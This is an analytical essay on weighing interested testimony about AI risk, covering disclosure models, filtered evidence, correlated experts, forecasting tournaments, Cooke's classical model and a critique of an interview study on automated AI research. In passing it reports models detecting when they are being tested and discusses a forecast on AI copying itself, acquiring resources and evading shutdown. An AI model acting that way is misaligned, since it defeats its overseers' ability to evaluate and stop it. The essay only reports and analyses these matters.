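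Some testimony comes with test results or documents that an outsider could verify. Milgrom modeled a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman discloses everything. For example, suppose several AI companies privately score their models for safety from 1 to 10, and each may publish its true score or say nothing. A company with a 10 will publish. Customers then know that the silent companies scored 9 or less, perhaps 5 on average, so companies with scores from 6 to 9 will publish too. That lowers the average for the rest, and more companies publish, until only those with the lowest score have nothing to gain by publishing.

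Treating silence as a bad sign works only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of AI companies' safety reports usually can't, because they don't know how many tests the company ran. Silence is a bad sign when a company has clearly run a test and could easily publish the result. Silence from a former employee who may have signed a non-disparagement agreement is much weaker evidence.

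Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests, each equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 100, and publishes the best three. On average these will be about 91, 82 and 73, while the average over all ten will be 50. A campaigner who publishes the three most alarming results out of ten makes equally ordinary results look bad. A journalist can correct for this by asking how many tests there were, as long as the answer is truthful.

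### Opposed advocates

Courts try to counter selective reporting by hearing both sides. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why it can make sense to pay two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. An investigator whose reward depends on the decision earns it by finding evidence for one side but loses it by then finding evidence for the other, and so has a reason to stop early. Two advocates, each rewarded if their own side wins, will both keep looking.

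The argument requires that the two sides be roughly equal, that a judge can verify their evidence, and that between them they have reason to look everywhere for it. The dispute about AI meets these conditions poorly. The companies control access to their unreleased models, so their critics can't search in the same places. Both camps may also gain from describing AI as very powerful, the companies because they sell it and the campaigners because they fear it, so both might fail to mention evidence that AI will remain weak.

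*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a well-informed decision-maker who understands the parties' motives may not need competing parties, because they already know what a party's silence means. Competition generally isn't enough for a poorly informed decision-maker, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Most newspaper readers are poorly informed in this sense. They know that Huang and Hubinger disagree, but not which facts either left out.

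Lefebvre and Martimort (2026) use a model of lobbying in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* to show that having two sides can even make silence harder to interpret. Suppose a safety nonprofit investigates a possible danger that a reader thinks is 20% likely to be real. The nonprofit has a 60% chance of discovering the truth and publishes only alarming results. It would stay silent with a probability of 0.40 if the danger were real and with certainty if it were not, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 and lowers the reader's estimate to 9%. If only a company had investigated, with the same chance of discovering the truth but publishing only reassuring results, its silence would have raised the estimate to 38%. When both investigate and both stay silent, the two effects cancel and the estimate stays at 20%.

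In a model they apply to climate and biodiversity policy, Lefebvre and Martimort conclude that opposed groups working on the same question feel less pressure to investigate it, because the audience blames neither of them for silence. The audience can't see how hard each group is looking, so it has to judge silence by how hard it expects each group to look. Outsiders may have little basis for such expectations about AI companies. But the model suggests that a company's silence should count most heavily against it on questions only the company can investigate, such as how an unreleased AI system behaves.

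### Filtered evidence

A report can mislead readers even if every fact in it is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book that Nate Soares presented at Harvard, made this point in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). He imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer never lies, but mentions only the signs that the diamond is there.

The essay (reproduced on the site Read the Sequences) also gives a simpler example with a coin. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. The table below shows three cases.

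| How the speaker chose | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips in advance and would have reported tails too | 89% |
| Would report any three heads, if there were at least three | 59% |
| Reported every head, so the other seven were tails | 6% |

The same true sentence can therefore be good or weak evidence that the coin favours heads, or strong evidence that it favours tails. A list of three alarming incidents or three reassuring evaluations is just as ambiguous until the speaker explains how they chose them.

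In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky and his readers concluded that each new point from an advocate should raise the listener's estimate a little, partly because it shows that the advocate hadn't run out. When the advocate stops, the estimate should fall, because the advocate apparently has nothing more to say. One commenter added that people usually present their best arguments first, so a weak first argument is already a bad sign. An interviewer can use this by asking "What else?" until the interviewee has nothing to add. The inference is less reliable for a newspaper quotation, since an editor may have decided where it stopped.

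### Arguments that a reader can check

Yudkowsky is an advocate who has spent much of his career warning about AI. That is no reason to doubt the figures for the coin, because anyone can recalculate them. If he had offered only an opinion about the coin, readers would have had to judge his knowledge and honesty.

Arguments about AI risk usually mix steps people can check with steps they can't. Coxon told Mills that it is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" that models detect when somebody is testing them. Researchers outside the companies can look for this behaviour in any model they have access to, and if they find it, Coxon's motives for mentioning it no longer matter. He also expects future systems to become powerful enough to end humanity, and no experiment on a present model can confirm that. His sincerity and judgement still matter for that prediction, even to a reader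 who has verified the claim about testing.

Checking an argument doesn't remove selection bias, because an advocate may offer one sound argument and leave out two equally sound ones for the other side. Checking also takes skill, and someone who can't follow a technical report has to trust another person's reading. A reader with the opposite stake is a good choice, because they would be glad to find a mistake.

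### Seventeen witnesses who share their sources

A large number of witnesses can make a claim look better supported than it is. If several experts read the same papers and discuss them with the same colleagues, they are likely to make the same mistakes. The earlier formula for circles of colleagues, with the whole sample as one circle, puts the worth of n witnesses at

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is now the correlation between their errors. For 17 interviewees with a correlation of 0.5, this is 17 / 9, or about two. A hundred interviewees would also be worth about two, because at this correlation the result can never exceed 1 / 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation among real AI experts. If it were only 0.1, the 17 would be worth between six and seven.

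When the correlation is 0.5, an 18th interviewee from the same group would add less than one-hundredth of an independent witness, whereas a well-informed person with entirely separate sources would add one full witness. Ten sceptics who all rely on Yann LeCun's arguments are no more independent than ten safety researchers who all rely on one alarming experiment. In either group, a fault in the shared source would make everyone wrong together. Agreement itself isn't the problem, since independent witnesses will also agree if they can all see the truth.

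Treating warnings as independent when they are not is probably the easiest way to give interested testimony too much weight. Suppose 17 campaigners each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.19. If the warnings were independent, a reader could multiply the ratios and would raise their probability from 20% to 82%. If the warnings were worth only about two independent ones, the reader would raise it to roughly 26%.

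### Discounting too much

Readers can also give an interested statement too little weight, and a common way to do so is to subtract for the same bias twice. The campaigner's figure of 0.80 in the first example already allows for her salary, so a reader who arrives at 23% and then goes back to 20% "because she would say that" has counted the salary again. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI researchers, those who joined the safety field averaged 23.5% and the original group averaged 8%, although nobody exaggerated. A reader who subtracted the 15.5-point gap from 23.5% to correct for selection into the field, and then subtracted it again for motivated judgement, would get an impossible risk of −7.5%.

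The witness may also have already adjusted the statement. If Coxon is right that executives soften their fears for the press, a reader who discounts an executive's public warning as hype may be lowering an estimate that was already too low. Readers should decide what caused a gap before correcting for it. Having a stake has measurably affected forensic experts and drug trials, so such corrections can be justified, but those measurements don't give a percentage to take off every estimate.

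A worse mistake is to treat a suspect witness's warning as evidence of safety. This would make sense only if the witness were more likely to warn about a safe system than a dangerous one, giving a likelihood ratio below 1. Even a campaigner who called every system dangerous would have a ratio of exactly 1, and would leave the reader's estimate at 20%. Yudkowsky warns against using filtered evidence as an excuse to ignore any argument you dislike. He points out that people annoyed by an opposing argument usually know their own side's best arguments already, so they have no reason to think the discussion is missing further evidence in their favour.

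*Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* explains the one exception, which is that a weak argument can reasonably lower a listener's belief in its conclusion if the listener expected the speaker to offer the best one available. If a well-funded campaign spent a year preparing its case and produced a single flimsy experiment, a reader could infer that it had found nothing better. A reader could infer the same about a company that defended a model with one irrelevant test. But the inference depends on the speaker having had the time, knowledge and freedom to make the best case, which is rarely true of a post on X or a few seconds of a television interview.

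## Checks that do not depend on trusting the witness

Readers weighing testimony from someone with a stake in the matter have to guess at the speaker's motives, and different guesses lead to different conclusions. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by comparing experts with people who have other stakes, having them work with their opponents, or checking their predictions against events. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has tried all three with AI forecasts.

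### Groups with different stakes

If safety researchers give high estimates because their careers depend on alarm about AI, people with other careers should give lower ones. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, allows this comparison. Some of its 169 participants specialized in a threat such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They explained their forecasts to one another and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

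In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For any AI-caused catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give these figures in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's 2024 report on a later project. Specialists also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because the tournament ended before ChatGPT was released.

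Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

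That pattern fits motivated judgement, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger will begin only when AI surpasses people. Someone who believes this would predict a fairly ordinary 2025 and a terrible 2060. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain this way, though they could come from spending time mostly with people who agree.

Superforecasters have interests too. They earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a year or two, and on many such questions the safe answer is that nothing dramatic will happen. A superforecaster who gives extinction a 20% chance may look more foolish with each year that humanity survives, but if extinction happened, nobody would be left to criticize one who had said 0.1%. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that superforecasters are only about 1.5% of a group that volunteered for forecasting contests,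 and that contest questions are much tidier than real problems. Some forecasters who became worried may also have left to work on AI safety.

The specialists weren't all experts on AI systems, either. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and described the tournament in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. According to the institute, the specialists included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, so McCluskey may not have met them. But the group also included generalists from think tanks, so its median doesn't represent the opinion of people who build AI.

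A gap between two groups doesn't show which of them is biased. Agreement between groups with different stakes is more informative, because their stakes are then unlikely to explain what they believe. The Forecasting Research Institute has found a good deal of agreement about how fast AI will progress. Since 2025 it has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. Two of the questions were about how long a software task an AI system can complete 80% of the time, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need.

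| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year in which AI can complete eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median forecast of the longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share who expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The superforecasters, who mostly don't depend on AI for a living, expected progress at least as fast as the experts did. The panel also considered AI that could outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all work that isn't physical, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. This makes it hard to dismiss the experts' forecasts of AI's capabilities as marketing,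 though the two groups could still disagree about whether AI will kill anyone.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company executives' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The executives may be exaggerating, or they may have seen unreleased systems that the panel hasn't.

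Readers of such surveys need to check exactly what the participants predicted. In 2025 the institute reported one answer as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but participants had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. Someone certain that progress would be slow could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording after objections from readers, including titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

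### Opponents who work together

In April and May 2023, the institute had people who disagreed about AI risk work on the question together. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them partly through staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

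Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views, then look for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The rest of the discussion was on an online forum. The sceptics also read a series of essays about AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

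| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent over eight weeks | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The estimates are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this very strictly, as human extinction or a collapse to fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably but permanently under machine control would not count. But the definition explains only part of the disagreement. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

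Persuasion doesn't explain most of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them credited how governments and the public reacted to AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned understanding a relevant argument better, and that argument was about how often other species had died out after humans arose.

Both sides could summarise each other's best arguments well, so ignorance of them is unlikely to explain the gap. After a median of 80 hours on the project, the sceptics still put the risk at about one in a thousand. This counts against Severin Field's suggestion that scepticism may come mostly from unfamiliarity with safety research, at least for people like these.

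### Which questions would narrow the gap

The most useful question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their estimate of catastrophe to about 23% if it didn't. The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of only about 5%. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 don't answer the question by themselves, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities.

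The figure is small partly because of arithmetic. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of it rising to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. No question can look very informative to sceptics in advance unless they expect to be surprised.

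Some of the questions that people argue about most made no difference to the median participant on either side, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. An interviewer who spends half an hour on economic growth may therefore learn little about why someone fears extinction.

Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. The median sceptic would go up to 1% if the tournament's superforecasters reached a median of at least 5% for extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues think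 the most likely reason is that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but if everyone in a group relies on the same sources and waits for the others to change their minds, the group can stay wrong for a long time.

The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. An interviewer who asked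 only whether AI was dangerous would not have learned most of this.

The project can't show which side is right. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so they don't represent any wider group. Their failure to converge doesn't prove bias. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists could collect new data on their disputes, while the participants in the AI project mostly had arguments and forecasts.

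### Predictions that have come due

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred, three of which were scores on standard tests for AI systems.

| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
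|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. For each of the four outcomes, dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between about 2.2 and 3.7 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress. The outcomes are not independent, because all four reflect language models improving faster than people expected. A single ratio of about 3, roughly the average, is therefore a safer reading than the 65 obtained by multiplying the four together.

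The specialists' advantage may also come from a habit of expecting rapid change in their own field, which would have hurt them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median specialist had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Specialists also made the larger overestimate of the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air. Across all the resolved questions, specialists answering within their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

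People who were more worried about extinction were neither more nor less accurate on these short-term questions. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. But the test is weak, because the questions covered energy and weapons as well as AI, and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicts no change. The institute deserves credit for publishing that result, since its own work is the study of forecasting.

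More fundamentally, scoring can't separate the two sides yet because specialists and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. The most worried participants were extreme only about the long term. People who made the same predictions for 2025 will get the same score on them, whichever of them is right about 2100.

The institute's newer panel has also been too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a very hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader objected that the test had only 15 problems, of which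 GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had together solved three, so the new model added only two. This is a good reason not to read much into the size of the jump, but the median expert had still expected a score of 33% to take five years.

A second forecast soon looked low as well. When the spring 2026 survey began, the longest software task that an AI system could complete 80% of the time took a human expert about an hour and a half. The median survey respondent expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

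These errors are good evidence that experts should expect AI capabilities to arrive sooner, but they don't show that experts underestimate the risk of extinction by a similar amount. In the institute's joint project, both sides expected AI to surpass people at most mental work by 2100, yet their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of two hundred. Somebody who moves that date from 2060 to 2035 leaves less time for safety research to succeed, but may still think that such systems will be easy to control. Similarly, a campaigner who predicted every test score correctly could still be wrong about what goals the systems will have.

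More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists put it at 9%. The answer will be informative about the pace of AI, unless Bostrom's own standards for human-level AI determine the answer.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed the classical model, which uses experts' scores to weight their judgments. Researchers first ask the experts about quantities whose true values the researchers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, chosen so that she sees a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

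These three numbers create four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pᵢ, and call the shares of true values that actually fall in each band sᵢ. The mismatch between them is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where an empty band adds nothing. The calibration score is approximately the probability that an expert whose ranges were exactly right would get a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. For N questions, researchers calculate it as the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND.

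An expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also measures information:

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of possible values that lies in band i. Narrower ranges score higher. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but is zero if calibration is below a chosen cutoff.

Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo answer ten questions about AI test results, each with an answer from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the ranges in the table are typical of all their answers and that the cutoff is 0.05.

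| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value, median, high value | 40, 50, 60 | 45, 50, 55 | 20, 50, 80 |
| True values in each of the four bands | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Information | 1.15 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| Calibration × information | 0.78 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| Final weight | 86% | 0% | 14% |

Ben gets no weight, even though he sounds the most precise, because the truth fell outside his ranges six times in ten, when it should have done so about once. The truth always fell within Cleo's ranges, but they were so wide that she gets much less weight than Ada.

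The researchers then ask how much damage AI agents will cause next year. Ada's answer implies a 30% chance that it will exceed $1 billion, Ben's 2% and Cleo's 10%. A simple average would be 14%, but the weighted average is 27%. If Ada had said 2% and Ben 30%, the weighted average would have been 3%. The weights depend only on the test questions, so experts can't gain influence by being alarmed or calm about AI, by being famous, or by sounding sure.

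But with only ten questions, luck can change the weights a great deal. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, while the groups differed little in accuracy. Where experts are about equally good, elaborate weights may add little to a simple median, and researchers should publish both the weighted result and the median.

An expert with a stake, such as Ada, could answer the test questions honestly to earn her weight, then shade her answer about damage to suit her employer. Motivated judgement could have the same effect without any dishonesty, because nobody's salary depends on an obscure test score. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking test questions whose answers would embarrass each side. They might ask a company's engineer how often its last model broke the rules in an outside evaluation, and a campaigner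 how many predicted incidents did not happen. Company staff may already know some of the answers, so the researchers would need to ask about results that are still unpublished or due within months.

Extinction is the hardest case for the model, because no test question closely resembles it. Researchers can ask about laboratory accidents, escaped AI agents or the speed of new regulation, and an expert who does well on all of these deserves more trust when forecasting the same topics for next year. Applying the same weights to extinction assumes that the skill carries over, and the tournament's results do not yet show which long-term view the more skilled forecasters support.

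## One interview study examined, and a design for the next

Researchers who interview experts about AI mostly collect reasons, and later events rarely show whether a reason was good. They also tend to promise anonymity, so they can't publish each person's forecasting record. Readers therefore have to judge such a study by whom the researchers reached, what they asked and how they sorted the answers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives enough detail for readers to do this.

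Severin Field, who had earlier surveyed AI experts about catastrophic risk, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could do the work of AI researchers. Such AI might design a better successor, which would design a better one still. The paper calls this an intelligence explosion if the process speeds up and no longer needs people. Two earlier interview studies of the subject had included only eight and five researchers.

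### Who took part

The team invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) agreed. Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion". Eight came from workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, on subjects such as models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through referrals and personal contacts. Field asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them, a sensible way to extend a snowball sample beyond one circle of acquaintances. He also used contacts from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study.

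| Group | Participants | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | 7 | Research scientists |
| Formerly at those companies | 4 | Research scientists |
| Universities | 9 | Three professors, one postdoctoral fellow, five PhD students |
| Other industry | 3 | Two scientists at large technology companies, one startup founder |
| Nonprofits | 2 | One forecasting researcher, one research scientist |

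The leading companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The paper calls all 25 participants "leading researchers", which overstates the standing of some of the students.

The literature searches and workshops, which supplied 15 of the 25 interviewees, led to people who already worked on the subject or had written about it. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem. If the student is right, the sample comes mainly from the minority who do.

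The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Participants could skip questions, change or withdraw their answers within 48 hours, and review their quotations before publication. The paper doesn't report how many participants changed a quotation. It says it will describe affiliations only in general terms, but an appendix names one participant's university.

### What the counts mean

According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants argued that this automation would make every other danger from AI worse by speeding up progress in general. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it.

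The 20 didn't necessarily expect an intelligence explosion. In 16 of the interviews, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, such as a shortage of computing power or data. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student explained that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data instead of what is exceptional. Someone can have these doubts and still rank automated research among the gravest risks, because the consequences would be so large if the doubts were wrong.

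The participants may also have been rating different things. Field defined the technology as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, and kept the definition broad to avoid leading participants. A good coding assistant arguably meets that definition already. Some participants may have been rating the danger of faster programming, while others were thinking of fully automated laboratories.

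The order of the questions could have raised the count too. Before Field asked how this risk compared with others, participants had discussed automated research at length, and those who didn't know *AI 2027* had heard a summary of it. In that scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI improves itself beyond human control within a year.

Several statements in the abstract don't match the rest of the paper. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. In the body, 20 people gave a clear answer about whether companies would keep them internal: 10 expected that, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Even if all six counted as expecting internal use, the total would be 16. The abstract also lists the concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, though it came up in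 only six interviews, compared with 18 for the worry about making other dangers worse. Finally, the abstract states that almost all participants favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but in the body only five clearly preferred such measures to fixed limits on what AI may do. The others may have liked both, but the paper gives no number for them.

Field read the transcripts and developed the categories alone. For the four charts that sort participants by opinion, including one on how serious they thought the risk was, the team had Anthropic's Claude classify each transcript separately. The paper reports no comparison of Claude's classifications with a person's. The published example prompt also included the participant's type of employer. A model trained on many descriptions of optimistic companies and sceptical universities might classify an ambiguous answer to fit that pattern,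 and so exaggerate the difference between the groups.

### Companies and universities

That difference is the paper's most interesting result. Most company researchers saw a clear path from today's systems to automated research. Academics gave more varied answers, and several expected major obstacles. All the company participants said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Many academics had hardly considered the idea.

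Participants explained the gap partly by incentives. Sceptics pointed out that AI companies answer to investors, so they have reason to overpromise and exaggerate what their systems can do. Academics answer to reviewers, who reward criticism. One PhD student said that anyone who raised these ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company scientist thought academics feared losing their funding.

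These remarks deserve different weights. The student had little to gain from criticising their own surroundings, and a professor likewise described scepticism as part of academic culture. The company scientist was explaining why people outside the industry disagree with it, which is easier than criticising one's own side. The sceptics' charge against the companies is equally convenient for sceptics. But anyone can confirm that the companies depend on investors, and the startup founder in the sample, while arguing a different point, said that the companies needed to raise another $20 billion every year.

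If both incentives work as described, they would produce a gap between the two sides even if neither knew more. Company staff may also know more. One former employee said that people inside had repeatedly seen predictions of failure prove wrong. Participants at the companies also mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them.

The four former employees could help separate these explanations. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed, which counts slightly against the idea that anyone who has seen the work becomes convinced. But four is a very small sample, some of them may still own shares, and their knowledge may be out of date.

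The comparison between current staff and academics also rests on small numbers. Suppose all seven company researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If employer and opinion were unrelated, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If the numbers had been six and four, chance would do so about one time in seven. Changing one classification in each group would therefore turn good evidence into weak evidence, so it matters that Claude knew where people worked. Both groups also included exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company scientist expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

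### The researchers' own positions

David Krueger, the paper's last author, founded Evitable, a nonprofit whose stated mission includes ending the "reckless race to develop superintelligent AI". In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times quoted him, as Evitable's chief executive, saying "We need to stop AI now." In *AI is not inevitable*, which announced the organisation, he wrote that his cause was just and the truth was on his side. He explained that he meant the risk was too big to take, not that disaster was certain.

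Evitable's appeal for donations set out plans for 2026, so Krueger may have founded it after the interviews. But in *David Krueger*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his time at the University of Cambridge, he had already described reducing existential risk from AI as the primary goal of his work. He has also spoken publicly about the study's exact subject. The headline of Morning Answer Chicago's *David Krueger on AI* presents him as calling self-improving AI an "insane thing no one should be doing".

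The paper names MATS as its funder but has no statement of the authors' interests. Readers would want one if the head of an industry lobby group had co-written a study that found experts unworried, and the same standard applies here. Evitable can use the figure of 20 out of 25 in its campaign. Field had also suggested in his earlier survey that sceptics often don't know the safety literature. He then conducted the interviews, developed the categories alone and reported that academics had given the subject little thought. He may be right both times, but nobody with a different expectation read the transcripts.

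The paper also omits the participants' interests. It gives each person's type of employer but not whether they own shares, even though 11 of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company.

Some evidence suggests that the team reported fairly. Evitable argues that governments could halt AI indefinitely without mass surveillance. Yet the paper reports that participants disagreed about whether "red lines" (limits that should trigger a strong response) were a good idea, and that some thought enforcing them would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. A campaigner who wanted only useful quotations would have left that out. The abstract's larger figures for secrecy and the concentration of power suit a campaign, but so few errors could easily come from carelessness.

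### What survives the corrections

The 20 people are 80% of those interviewed but only 11% of those invited. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on the views of the 157 who didn't take part. Neither extreme is likely, but a large error is easy to imagine. If people with this view were four times as likely as others to agree to an interview, the true share would be 50%. In that case, 22% of the people with this view and about 5% of the others would have accepted, which is plausible for an interview of up to an hour on a subject that many researchers rarely consider.

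Even if all 182 people had responded, the results couldn't have shown what percentage of the profession holds a given view, because the team chose them for their work on the subject or through contacts. Field and colleagues recognise this and don't claim a consensus among AI researchers, but the counts at the start of the abstract may still lead readers to infer one.

The study does show that researchers at leading companies and universities hold the view. A handful of honest participants would be enough to establish that, so the finding would hold even if Claude had misclassified half of the 20. It matters because some critics say only campaigners are worried.

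The reasons participants gave also remain useful, because readers can examine them without knowing who gave them. For instance, participants said in 12 interviews that a company might keep its best system to itself because selling it would help competitors, and in ten because serving customers uses up computing power needed for research. A former company scientist suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million. Participants also mentioned ten times that the need to satisfy investors and earn revenue favours public release. An economist could test either argument against the companies' accounts.

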